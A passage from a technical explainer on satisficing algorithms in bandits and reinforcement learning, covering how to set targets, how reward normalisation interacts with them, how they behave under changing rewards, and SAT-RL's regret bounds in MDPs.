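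*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) tests what happens when the target is too high. The experiment used RS, the rule that plays the arm with the highest n_i(E_i − ℵ), where ℵ is the target. Each bandit had eight arms, with reward probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged results over 1,000 runs with ℵ halfway between the two highest reward probabilities, and over another 1,000 with ℵ = 1.0, the top of the scale. They measured ordinary regret because satisficing regret grows under any rule when the target is unattainable.

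With the halfway target, RS had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, the simplified algorithm that did best in Michel and colleagues' experiments. RS's regret grew linearly when ℵ was fixed at 1.0.

The cause is the running total behind RS. If no arm meets the target, every pull lowers the chosen arm's total on average, until another arm overtakes it. In the long run, each arm gets a share of the pulls inversely proportional to the gap between its mean and the target. For arms with means of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a target of 1.0, the shares are about 18%, 27% and 55%, and the agent loses about 0.13 per round indefinitely. With a target of 0.9, the best arm's share rises to 65% and the loss falls to about 0.10. If the designer mistakes the scale and sets ℵ = 10, the three shares are almost equal, and the agent does barely better than choosing at random.

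Shinriki and colleagues' remedy is to lower the target as evidence comes in. In each round, their procedure goes like this:

1. Find the arm with the highest average so far, r_g.
2. For every other arm j, calculate τ_j = exp(−n_j D_j). Here n_j is the number of times the agent has played arm j, and D_j is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a 0-or-1 reward with arm j's average, r_j, and one with the average r_g. A τ_j near 1 means there is little evidence that arm j is worse, and a τ_j near 0 means there is a lot.
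3. Convert τ_j into a candidate target, r_g + (r_g − r_j) × τ_j/(1 − τ_j).
4. Use the highest candidate as the target for this round, unless the original target is lower.

Suppose two arms have averages of 0.8 and 0.6 after 10 pulls each. Then D_j is 0.105, τ_j is 0.35 and the target drops from 1.0 to 0.91. If the averages stay the same, RS plays the better arm until it has had 28 pulls, then returns to the weaker one. Once the weaker arm has had 40 pulls, the target is only 0.803, and the better arm reaches about 2,600 pulls before RS tries the weaker one again. With ℵ fixed at 1.0, RS would return to the weaker arm once the better one had reached 80 pulls.

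In the simulations that started from ℵ = 1.0, the adjusted rule had lower regret than both fixed-target RS and SAT-UCB+. It stops the endless exploration, at least in bandits like these. It can't raise a target that is too low, because step 4 never sets the target above its original value. It also assumes rewards of 0 or 1, so it helps a designer who set the target too high on a known scale, but not one who doesn't know the scale.

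The proof of finite regret no longer applies. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi extended it to a moving target, provided that the target ends up between the two best means. But when the original target is unattainable, the adjusted one always stays above the best average seen so far, so nothing ensures that it settles in that interval. The agent is never satisfied and keeps rechecking weaker arms at longer and longer intervals, much as a maximiser does. Shinriki and colleagues don't claim that their rule is optimal, and they tested it only with fixed reward probabilities.

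### What training code does to rewards

Training code for deep networks often changes rewards to keep learning stable. Some of these changes are easy to undo before comparing a value with ℵ, but others destroy information needed for the comparison.

Clipping belongs to the second group. The original DQN could learn many Atari games with the same settings because its designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts for no more than eating a pellet. A clipped return of 50 could come from 50 ghosts or 50 pellets, so no clipped target corresponds to a score of, say, 10,000. Clipping also changes what a maximiser aims for. The clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while an agent with unclipped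 rewards and PopArt learned to hunt ghosts.

PopArt doesn't interfere with a target if the designer compares the target with predictions in the original units. The network predicts a normalised value, which PopArt converts back to those units by multiplying by a scale σ and adding a shift μ. Both change as the agent sees larger or smaller returns, but each time PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that the converted predictions stay exactly the same.

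For example, if μ = 50 and σ = 10, a normalised prediction of 1 represents a return of 60. If μ then rises to 80 and σ to 20, PopArt changes the normalised prediction to −1, which still represents 60. A target of ℵ = 60 remains valid as long as the agent compares it with predictions converted back to returns. If the designer instead hard-coded the target as a normalised value of 1, it now represents a return of 100.

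Many policy-learning algorithms skip this conversion. They subtract the average of recent returns, divide by their standard deviation and use the result to update the policy. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that shifting rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't affect standard policy-gradient learning with returns normalised this way. That is useful for a maximiser, but a target in these units moves with the agent's performance, so the agent can't keep meeting a target above zero for long. If returns average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, a target of +1 means a return of 60. If the average rises to 90 and the standard deviation stays at 10, the same target means a return of 100.

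Language-model training often does this separately for each prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an answer then earns credit for beating the other answers to the same prompt, not just for having a high reward. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and 0.7 is good enough. Training will still push the model away from the fourth answer. If the designer caps every reward at 0.7 before the answers are compared, all four tie and training favors none of them. However, the cap applies the target to each answer instead of the average, so a model can no longer make up for a bad answer with an excellent one.

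Naik and colleagues propose reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward per step. In one of their examples, an agent cycles through three states and earns 3 once per cycle, for an average of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary values of the states are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96, and the centred values are 1.07, −1.03 and −0.04. If every reward were 5 higher, the centred values would be the same. This is why Wan and colleagues found that centering completely removed the harm from adding 100 to every reward. It also means that centred values can't show whether the agent is doing well enough.

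The algorithm stores its estimate of the average reward, so the information missing from the centred values can be recovered. A designer can compare the estimate with a target for reward per step, or divide it by 1 − γ and add the result to the centred values to recover the ordinary values. The division is risky while the agent is still learning. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in the average becomes an error of 10 in every value, unless the centred values have adjusted to offset it.

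Later methods compress large values instead. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, an agent that learns many kinds of task with the same settings. It uses the symlog function, which replaces a positive number x with log(x + 1) and treats negative numbers symmetrically. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) applies symlog to PPO, a popular policy-learning algorithm. In one version, the value network learns to predict compressed returns by minimising squared error, and the code then decompresses its predictions.

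A network trained this way learns the average of the compressed returns, and reversing the compression doesn't give the average return. If a policy earns 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, its expected return is 500, but the network's estimate will be about 31. With ℵ = 400, the agent would reject this policy even though its expected return exceeds the target.

Reward models have no fixed zero. Developers train them on people's choices between pairs of answers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that only the difference between two scores matters in the standard Bradley–Terry model. Two equally accurate models could score the same answer 1.5 and 4.5, so a target of 3 would reject it under one model and accept it under the other. More data won't fix the zero, since *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves only that the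 estimates approach the true reward up to an additive constant. Setting the target as a difference from a reference answer's score avoids the problem. If an answer scores 1 point more than the reference, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, wherever the zero is.

### Where a target can come from

Reverdy and colleagues called choosing a satisfaction threshold an open problem in 2015, and Shinriki and colleagues still list their model's reliance on an externally set target as a limitation. In deep reinforcement learning, a designer has four main options for setting the target.

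The task may supply the target. In Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's example, an animal has to find food about once every two days. If the reward is 1 on days when it finds food and 0 on other days, ℵ should be at least 0.5. The meaning of this target doesn't depend on the algorithm, and anyone can check whether the agent has met it. But the target is only usable if the reward is in the task's own units. Designers often add small bonuses to speed up learning, and an agent that collects enough of them could reach 0.5 without finding enough food. The designer also has to check separately whether any policy can meet the requirement.

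A second source for the target is a reference policy, such as the system already in use. The reference policy already achieves its average return, so the target is attainable. Measuring that return with the new agent's reward function puts the target on the same scale as the agent's rewards, even when the function's shift and scale are unknown. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) similarly uses the 85th percentile of the scores of a base model's answers as a reference value, and gives rapidly diminishing credit for rewards above it.

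However, a percentile of single outcomes may be too high to reach as an average. An arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise has an 85th percentile of 1 but a mean of 0.6. A target taken from a reference policy also isn't based on what the task requires, so matching the old system may not be good enough if that system was poor.

The designer can also set the target as a fraction of the attainable range. Van Hasselt and colleagues report Atari scores on a scale where a random player gets 0 and a human gets 1. If random play earns 100 points and a human earns 1,100, a target of 0.7 on that scale means 800 points. Doubling every score or adding 50 to each one changes both ends of the range, and the target changes with them.

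Setting a target as a fraction of the return range requires both the lowest and the highest possible return. A target of "90% of the best return" fails when returns are negative. If the best possible return is −100, the target is −90, which is unattainable. A harder problem is that nobody knows the best possible return for a new task. If the designer uses the best return found so far, the target rises with every improvement, so it becomes a tolerance for how far the agent can fall short of the optimum instead of a fixed standard.

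Finally, the target can adapt during learning, as Simon suggested, which needs the least advance knowledge. Michel and colleagues give one reason to expect a benefit. When the target was unattainable, SAT-UCB+ did better the closer the target was to the best mean, and its ordinary regret became nearly constant when the two were almost equal. The researchers leave open how much a learner could gain by moving its target towards the best mean, and they don't expect constant regret in every case.

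An adaptive target can also drift from what the designer wanted. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), simulated managers set their aspirations using a moving average of past changes in performance. After a run of declines, a manager's aspiration can turn negative, so a further decline counts as acceptable. This may be realistic for managers, but it would be a poor rule for an agent with a safety requirement.

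Tamatsukuri and Takahashi suggest finding the highest achievable return by running several agents in parallel with different targets. If returns lie between 0 and 1,000, nine agents could aim for 100, 200, and so on up to 900. If the agent with a target of 600 succeeds and the one with 700 fails, the highest achievable return probably lies between them, and nine more agents can narrow the interval to 10 points. With neural networks, a failed run is weaker evidence that the target is out of reach, because the agent may have failed to learn a policy that would reach it.

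When the task supplies a requirement, that requirement is the best of the four choices, with a reference policy as a check that it is attainable. The other two are better for finding a task's reward scale than for deciding what is good enough.

### Signs of a target that is too high or too low

If the target ℵ is too high, the agent keeps exploring, switching between options long after its estimates have stopped changing, and none of those estimates reaches ℵ. With RS, the shares of pulls level off without any arm becoming dominant. The problem is harder to spot with SAT-UCB, which falls back on maximising when no arm meets the target. The only sign may be that it never stays in its satisficing step for long.

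The same behaviour early in training may only mean that the agent hasn't learned enough yet. Training a maximiser with the same budget helps distinguish this from a target that is out of reach. If the maximiser's return also levels off below ℵ, that algorithm probably can't reach the target, whether or not a better policy exists.

A target that is too low is harder to notice because the agent appears to do well: it settles almost at once, and satisficing regret stays at zero. When ℵ = 0, an arm's RS value is the number of rewards it has produced, so the agent stays with the first arm that produces one. In the three-arm bandit, if the agent breaks ties at random, it gets stuck on the worst arm permanently in about 22% of runs.

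A designer can detect a target ℵ that is too low by repeating the run. If the agents settle quickly on different options, with widely different returns that all exceed ℵ, each is keeping the first option it found that met the target. The target is too low if the designer would care which of these agents is deployed.

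## Check what happens when rewards change over time

Suppose a learner with a target of ℵ = 0.6 has settled on an arm with a mean of 0.7. Later, another arm may improve, or the learner's own arm may get worse. A maximiser has to watch for both, but a satisficer only has to watch its own arm.

Suppose a satisficer has a target of 0.6 and plays an arm with a mean reward of 0.7. If another arm rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the satisficer doesn't detect the change, because it only observes rewards from the arm it plays. Its ordinary regret starts growing by 0.2 a round, but its satisficing regret stays flat. If its own arm drops from 0.7 to 0.3, each further pull falls 0.3 short of the target on average. The total shortfall then depends on how soon the satisficer's estimate for that arm falls below 0.6.

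### How fast an average falls

Suppose an arm's mean reward drops from 0.7 to 0.3 after 1,000 pulls, and the learner averages all the rewards it has received from that arm. After n more pulls, the average is about (700 + 0.3n)/(1,000 + n), which falls to 0.6 when n is about 333. By then the learner has lost about 100 in total reward compared with earning 0.6 per pull since the drop.

The full-history average falls to the target once the total shortfall since the drop equals the surplus built up before it. Here the surplus was 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, so the loss is 100 whatever the new mean is. The loss grows with the time the arm was good, so after 10,000 good pulls it would be 1,000.

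An average over only the last 100 pulls falls to 0.6 after 25 bad pulls, with a loss of about 7.5, no matter how long the arm was good. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) analysed two maximising rules, one that uses this kind of sliding window and one that gradually discounts old rewards.

But averages over fewer pulls are noisier. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the arm's mean is still 0.7, the 100-pull average is below 0.6 a little over 1% of the time. Over a long run, the learner will therefore repeatedly abandon a good arm. With a 400-pull window, such false alarms are very rare, but the learner takes 100 bad pulls to react to the drop.

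### Why the loss no longer stops growing

The constant bounds for fixed rewards rely on averages that become more reliable with every pull. If an arm's mean reward can change, an average of 10,000 past rewards can be precise but out of date.

Zhang and colleagues prove their lower bound with two arms, one Δ above the target and the other Δ below it, which swap places at times the learner doesn't know. If the swaps divide the run of T rounds into L stretches, with L at least 2, the worst-case satisficing regret of any algorithm is at least of order L log(Δ²T/L)/Δ. A learner that knew the times could restart a constant-regret algorithm after each swap, and its regret would depend on L but not on T.

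The logarithm comes from guarding against false alarms. Over T rounds, there are about T chances for bad luck to look like a real change. To keep false alarms rare, the learner has to wait for evidence that luck would produce only about once in T rounds. That takes on the order of log T/Δ² pulls, and if the change is real, each of those pulls adds Δ to the regret.

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this growth rate:

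1. Play the arms in turn until a cautious estimate of one of them reaches ℵ. That arm becomes the leader.
2. Play the leader and start a fresh record of its rewards. After each pull, average the last 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and add a safety margin to each average.
3. If any of these totals is below ℵ, drop the leader and go back to step 1.

The margins are wide, at about √(75/w) for w pulls with two arms and T = 10,000. So in the example above, the algorithm would need about 950 bad pulls to drop the arm, compared with 333 for the plain average. A designer could tighten the margins here, because they allow for noisier rewards than 0s and 1s. However, the algorithm's delay doesn't grow with the number of earlier good pulls. After 5,000 good pulls, the plain average would need 1,667 bad ones, while the algorithm would still need about 950.

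Going from a constant loss to one that grows with log T makes a fairly small difference by itself, since log T only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. The number of changes, L, matters more. If good arms keep failing every few thousand rounds, L grows in proportion to T, and so does the loss.

Zhang and colleagues show that unmodified Simple-Sat still has constant satisficing regret when rewards change over time, as long as one arm stays above the target throughout and no arm ever goes from meeting the target to missing it. Arms can improve any number of times.

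### What a maximiser pays

Maximisers lose more than satisficers when rewards change. Garivier and Moulines measure ordinary regret against whichever arm is best at each moment. They show that if a rule has regret R over T rounds when nothing changes, a temporary improvement in a poor arm can raise its regret to at least a constant times T/R. For the standard rule UCB1, whose R grows as log T, this bound is of order T/log T. No rule can keep its regret below order √T both with and without changes.

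For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. These figures leave out constants and measure different losses, but they differ because a maximiser has to keep giving up reward to test arms it has rejected, in case they have improved, while a satisficer gets its evidence from the arm it is already playing.

When RS has a target between the two best means, its ordinary regret R stays finite, so T/R in the same formula grows in proportion to T. If an inferior arm becomes the best, RS can therefore miss it for the rest of the run.

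Garivier and Moulines simulated 10,000 rounds with three arms whose mean rewards were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third arm's mean rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000. UCB1 found the improved arm quickly but took a very long time to leave it after the fall. The rules with windows or discounting were much faster. A satisficer with a target of 0.45 that had settled on the 0.5 arm would have had no satisficing regret from either change, but it would have missed an average reward of 0.4 per round for 2,000 rounds, or 800 in total.

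Gradual change also increases regret. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, take the largest change in any arm's mean from each round to the next, and assume these changes sum to at most V. With K arms and T rounds, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to a factor that depends on K, so it grows in proportion to T if V does. Whether an algorithm forgets old rewards seems to matter more than how it forgets them. Wei and Srivastava's *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) shows that periodic resets, sliding windows and discounting all achieve the best possible order.

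A maximiser can also ignore changes that don't matter much. The algorithm in Suk and Kpotufe's *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021) restarts its exploration only when no arm has stayed close enough to the best over every stretch of time. If a new arm takes a lead of 0.1 and loses it within about 100 rounds, that doesn't trigger a restart. But the algorithm still has to replay rejected arms on a schedule, which a learner with a fixed target doesn't need to do while its current arm meets the target.

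### When every arm moves at once

A fixed target is sensitive to changes that affect every option equally, a weakness that maximising doesn't have. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, simulate a test of two versions of a website. Visitors' behaviour shifts quickly in ways that affect both versions equally, while the difference between the versions changes slowly. In their example, which version is better changes only five times in 1,000 periods. The regret of the maximising rules they tried depended on how fast the difference changed and hardly at all on the shared shifts.

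Shared shifts do affect a satisficer, just as adding a constant to every reward does. If a bad week lowers two versions' mean rewards from 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.5, a satisficer with a target of 0.6 abandons the better version to search for one that meets the target, though neither does. Setting the target as a margin over a reference version would fix this, but the learner would have to keep playing the reference to know its current mean.

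Min and Russo's own form of satisficing avoids the problem because it accepts any arm close enough to the current best. One of their benchmarks keeps the same arm until that arm is more than D below the best, then switches to the best. When two arms keep overtaking each other by small margins, this benchmark hardly ever switches, so the learner needs much less information to follow it. To use the method, the learner must know the statistical process by which rewards change.

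Sometimes a changing arm isn't worth learning about. In an example from Liu, Kuang and Van Roy's *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022), a player earns a dollar for each head and can toss either of two coins. The first is known to land heads 99% of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, and before each round there is a 99% chance that someone replaces it with a new coin of unknown type. Thompson sampling picks the second coin almost half the time and earns at most 75 cents a round on average, while always tossing the first coin earns 99 cents.

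Liu and colleagues say that information about the mystery coin has low durability, since it is usually worthless by the next round. Their alternative, predictive sampling, favours exploring arms whose rewards help predict future rewards, and it beat Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated. A satisficer with a target of 0.9 would choose correctly in the coin problem without considering durability, because the known coin already meets the target.

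### Pseudo-forgetting in RS

RS appears to have a form of forgetting built in. Shinriki and colleagues show that it chooses the same arms as a rule that gives arm i the estimate

q_i = (1 − ρ_i)ℵ + ρ_i E_i,

where ρ_i is the arm's share of all pulls so far and E_i is its average reward. When the agent abandons an arm and plays others, ρ_i shrinks and the estimate drifts back to the target. The authors call this pseudo-forgetting, because the agent keeps all its data and only the weight on the data changes.

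They simulated two arms that gave a reward with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, with ℵ = 0.6. The agent alternated between the arms for 100 rounds and then chose for itself. By the formula, the weaker arm's estimate should be about 0.4 at round 100, 0.58 at round 1,000 and 0.598 at round 10,000. In the simulation, the estimate returned to 0.6, while an ordinary Bayesian estimate stayed where it was. The estimates from two models that actually discard old evidence also returned to 0.6.

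The abandoned arm's estimate rises towards 0.6, but this doesn't bring the agent any closer to trying the arm again, so it doesn't help when rewards change. Multiplying every arm's surplus over the target by the total number of pulls leaves the ranking unchanged and gives the running total n_i(E_i − ℵ), which stays fixed while an arm goes unplayed. The abandoned arm's total is about −20 at both round 100 and round 10,000.

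RS reacts more slowly than a full-history average. At round 1,000, the better arm has a total of about 950 × 0.2 = 190. If its mean then falls to 0.3, its average falls to the target after 633 pulls, but RS doesn't switch until the total falls to −20, after 700 pulls. Shinriki and colleagues again used only fixed reward probabilities, so their simulation shows how the estimates move but doesn't test whether RS can cope with drift.

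### Change that comes from learning

In deep reinforcement learning, the values of an agent's actions change even if its environment never does, partly because its own policy changes. For the apple shopper described earlier, the value of walking to the market rises from 3 to 6 once the shopper learns to buy two packs. If its target is 5 and it rules out walking before then, it rejects an action that would later be good enough.

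Another reason is bootstrapping, which means calculating one estimate from another. In the earlier Q-learning example, the estimate moved towards 3.7 because the highest next value was 3. If the agent later raises that value to 5, the same experience moves the estimate towards 5.5. If 5 turns out to be too high, the estimate comes back down. An action's estimated value can therefore rise above a target such as 4.5 and later fall below it.

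The training data change as well. A new policy takes the agent to different states, and training the network on those states alone alters its estimates for others. The network's estimate for an untried action can therefore keep changing without new evidence about that action, unlike the average for an unplayed bandit arm, which stays fixed.

This makes it risky to stop exploring as soon as one estimate passes ℵ. The agent will keep getting evidence about the action it chose, so it can find out if that estimate was too high. But if it was, the agent will have to fall back on alternatives it last tried under an older, worse policy.

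One remedy is to let exploration restart. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, adapted RS to a DQN. Their agent explores until some action's estimated value exceeds the target for the current state, and explores again if the value falls below the target. It repeatedly multiplies its counts of past choices by 0.9, so old choices soon have little effect. It also raises its targets for individual states when its average return over 100 episodes is below the overall target.

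That average covers a window of episodes, so it responds to changes with a delay. If an agent that had always earned the target return of 1 suddenly earned nothing, ten failed episodes would lower the average only to 0.9. Each state's target would then move a tenth of the way from the agent's highest value estimate to the overall target.

In a navigation task with 49 possible end points, the agent still occasionally visited places far from the reward after it had learned the route. Tsuboya and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent could adapt if the reward moved. They never moved the reward, so the evidence for adaptation is only suggestive.

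### Other learners

When several agents learn together, each one's rewards depend on what the others do. The bandit bounds above don't cover this case, because they apply only when the learner's choices don't affect how rewards change.

*Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998), by Karandikar and colleagues, presents the classic model of satisficers who adapt to each other. Two players repeatedly play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. A player whose payoff meets its aspiration repeats its action. Otherwise it may switch, and a larger shortfall makes switching more likely. Each player's aspiration moves gradually towards the payoffs it gets, with an occasional small random shock. If aspirations adjust slowly enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

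For example, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. If both players' aspirations are 2, mutual defection satisfies neither, so they keep switching until they happen to cooperate at the same time. Both are then satisfied and keep cooperating. If aspirations fall quickly, they may reach 1 before this happens, and the players settle for mutual defection.

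How fast the aspiration adjusts also matters for a single learner. Suppose an arm's mean falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.3 over 4,000 rounds, and in each round the learner moves its aspiration 1% of the way towards the current mean. The aspiration is then never more than about 0.01 above the mean, so the learner is never more than slightly dissatisfied, even though its average reward falls by more than half.

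## Estimate the exploration savings when there are many states

A bandit learner can try any arm at any time, but an agent in an MDP may need many steps to reach a state where the action it wants to learn about is available. A satisficer's total loss can still stop growing, but the proven upper bounds on that loss are so high that they don't establish any practical saving in exploration.

Satisficing regret first needs a new definition. Suppose an agent repeats a three-step circuit and earns 1 at the end of each lap, an average of 1/3 per step. If the target ℵ is 0.3, this policy is good enough, although two of its three steps earn nothing. Michel (2024) points out in *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning* that some MDPs have policies that meet the target on average but no policy that meets it with every action. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner therefore compare ℵ with the current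 policy's average reward per step. With ℵ = 0.3, each step under a policy that averages 0.2 adds 0.1 to satisficing regret, and steps under a policy that averages 0.3 or more add nothing.

### Information that takes several steps to reach

Every pull in a bandit gives the learner information about the arm it chose. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) contrasts tossing coins, where each result depends only on the coin, with a dialogue, where earlier messages affect later replies. An assistant helping someone replace a light bulb may first have to ask about the wattage, which is worth doing only because the assistant can then give better advice.

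Delays like this can make undirected exploration impractically slow. Suppose a building has 20 rooms in a row, each with two doors. One door leads onwards and the other back to the first room, and the only reward is behind the onward door of the last room. An agent that picks doors at random needs about 2.1 million choices on average to reach the reward. An agent that remembers where each door leads, and returns to where it left off after each mistake, needs about 125.

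Simple-Sat, the basic bandit algorithm, plays a random arm whenever no arm looks good enough. With 20 arms, random play finds any particular arm in 20 tries on average, but in the building it would take millions. A satisficer in an MDP therefore has to plan its exploration, just as a maximiser does.

The usual measure of how hard it is to move between states in an MDP is its diameter, D. For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter is the largest of these averages. If it is finite, the agent can reach any state from any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

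### How SAT-RL works

Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's main algorithm, SAT-RL, appeared in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 2025. It knows the lists of S states and A actions but not the rewards or transition probabilities, and it estimates both from experience. For travel it relies on GOSPRL, an existing method for collecting a requested number of samples in an unknown MDP. SAT-RL goes like this:

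1. Try every action in every state at least S + 1 times. If some state still looks unreachable in the estimated model, keep exploring until none does.
2. Compute the best policy for the estimated model.
3. If that policy's estimated average reward is at least ℵ, play it until the agent has visited every state that the policy keeps returning to. Then go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, try every action in every state S more times, and go back to step 2.

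If the diameter is finite and the best policy's average reward is above ℵ, SAT-RL's expected satisficing regret stays below a constant however long the run, for much the same reason as in a bandit. If the agent plays a policy that only looks good enough, it keeps collecting data about the states and actions that policy uses, and the policy's estimated reward eventually falls below ℵ. If no policy looks good enough, the extra samples in step 4 improve the whole model until the best policy's estimated reward rises above ℵ.

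A maximiser generally can't stop in this way. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that in many MDPs, any learner whose average regret falls to zero must keep making suboptimal choices forever. These MDPs have a confusable alternative, another MDP that the learner can't rule out by playing optimally.

Hajiabolhassan and Ortner show that, as in bandits, SAT-RL's ordinary regret is also constant if the target ℵ lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best policies.

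### How large the constant is

Let Δ* be the distance by which the best policy's average reward exceeds ℵ. The leading term of the bound is

AS²D^(7/2)/Δ*²,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With 4 actions, 100 states, a diameter of 50 and Δ* = 0.1, it comes to about 3.5 × 10¹². Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can't lose that much in fewer than 3.5 trillion steps. At 1,000 steps a second, that would take more than a century.

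Most of this number comes from two requirements. The first is that the model must be accurate. If its rewards and transition probabilities are off by ε, its estimate of the best policy's average reward can be off by as much as ε(D + 1), because a wrong turn may take D steps to correct. To recognise that the best policy meets ℵ, the agent needs ε below 0.1/51, or about 0.002. This requires on the order of D²/Δ*² rounds of step 4, which is 250,000 here.

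The second is travel. Each round of step 4 collects 40,000 samples, and GOSPRL's guarantee allows on the order of AS²D^(3/2) steps to collect them, or about 14 million. Over 250,000 rounds, this gives the 3.5 trillion. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner count each of these steps as a loss of 1, the largest possible, so the true loss is probably smaller.

Michel had earlier analysed a simpler algorithm for MDPs in which each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. With the same numbers of states and actions, and with the best policy 0.1 above the target and the nearest inadequate one 0.1 below it, his bound allows about 3.2 billion steps under inadequate policies, roughly a thousandth of SAT-RL's leading term. An agent in such an MDP can learn where every action leads in one pass, then take the shortest route to whatever it needs to sample.

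### When the constant beats a maximiser's bound

UCRL2 is a standard maximising algorithm for MDPs. It considers all the models that are consistent with its data and plays the best policy of the most favourable one. With high probability, its ordinary regret after T steps is at most

34DS√(AT log(T/δ)),

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With δ = 1/(3T), as in Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's analysis, this bound reaches 3.5 × 10¹² after about 1.9 trillion steps.

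That crossing point means very little, because no agent can lose more than 1.9 trillion in 1.9 trillion steps, and both bounds are still higher than that. The leading term also leaves out factors that appear in the proof. Including a factor of 4 and a logarithm raises the number of rounds of step 4 from 250,000 to about 20 million, and the bound to 2.8 × 10¹⁴. GOSPRL's own constants would raise it further.

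Later maximisers also improve on UCRL2. *From Satisficing to Optimization in Online Reinforcement Learning*, a research proposal by Ortner, reports that they achieve regret of order √(HSAT), which is the best possible. H measures how much the agent's starting state can affect its total reward, and it is at most D. The table uses H = 50 and ignores constants and logarithms in this newer bound.

| Maximiser's bound | Steps until 3.5 × 10¹² is lower | Steps until 2.8 × 10¹⁴ is lower |
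|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | 2 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| √(HSAT) | 6 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁴ |

The comparison slightly favours SAT-RL, because the maximisers' bounds measure loss against the best policy, and the maximisers' shortfall below ℵ would be smaller. Current proofs therefore give a designer no reason to expect SAT-RL to lose less than a good maximiser over any realistic run. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner report no experiments that could show whether SAT-RL does better than its bound.

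The full bound has another large term, which grows with the cube of the worst-case diameter. This is the longest average time that any policy takes to get from one state to another, counting only journeys with a finite average. It can be very large because it includes policies that usually move away from the destination. Suppose a corridor has ten rooms, and each attempt to move left or right succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise sends the agent the opposite way. The ordinary diameter is about 11, but an agent that always tries to go left will take about 545 million steps on average to get from the left end to the right end.

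The same term is divided by the square of the smallest shortfall of any policy below ℵ. With 4 actions and 100 states there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰, so one of them may well fall short by a tiny amount, which would make the term very large. In bandits, SELECT removed this problem by testing one candidate at a time. Applying it directly to an MDP, with every policy as an arm, would give a bound proportional to 10⁶⁰. Michel similarly points out that treating policies as arms ignores the data they can share when they have actions in common, as many do.

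### What the true loss could be

Known lower bounds don't rule out a much better result. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner prove that for any algorithm, any number of states S and any number of actions A above one, there is an MDP in which the algorithm's satisficing regret is at least order AS/Δ, where Δ is the smallest shortfall below the target. With 4 actions, 100 states and Δ = 0.1, AS/Δ is 4,000.

The proof spreads the arms of a bandit over a ring of states. In each state, all but one of the actions work like bandit arms and leave the agent where it is. The remaining action earns nothing and moves the agent to the next state. Learning here can't be easier than in the original bandit, because the agent has to move between states to reach all the arms.

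Hajiabolhassan and Ortner suspect that the true lower bound also contains a factor of D, since longer distances should make learning harder. They also think several features of their upper bound are artefacts of the proof, including the square on Δ* and the high power of the worst-case diameter. The gap between 4,000 and 3.5 trillion therefore mostly reflects the limits of current proofs, and real savings may be much larger than the upper bound suggests.

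There is a precedent for such an improvement in bandit research. Suppose two arms have means of 0.8 and 0.3, and the target ℵ is 0.79. Michel and colleagues' bound for Simple-Sat is about 9,800, almost all of which comes from the better arm being only 0.01 above the target. Ortner describes a newer bound for the two-armed case, of order log(1/Δ*)/Δ, where Δ is now the difference between the arms' means. For this bandit, that is about 9, ignoring constant factors.

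It isn't clear how much regret a learner must incur when the target is just below the best option. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner write that nobody had a lower bound that depends on Δ*, even for bandits, but Feng and colleagues proved one of order 1/Δ* alongside SELECT. Ortner cites another algorithm whose upper bound depends only on how far the bad arms fall short, not on Δ*. The two results are compatible if the bandits used to prove the lower bound also have a bad arm just below ℵ.

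Ortner considers it an open question which quantities are even relevant for MDPs. The diameter probably is, but the worst-case diameter and similar measures may not be. He doesn't expect to answer this within one project, since the equivalent question for maximisers took more than ten years to settle.

### If no policy meets the target

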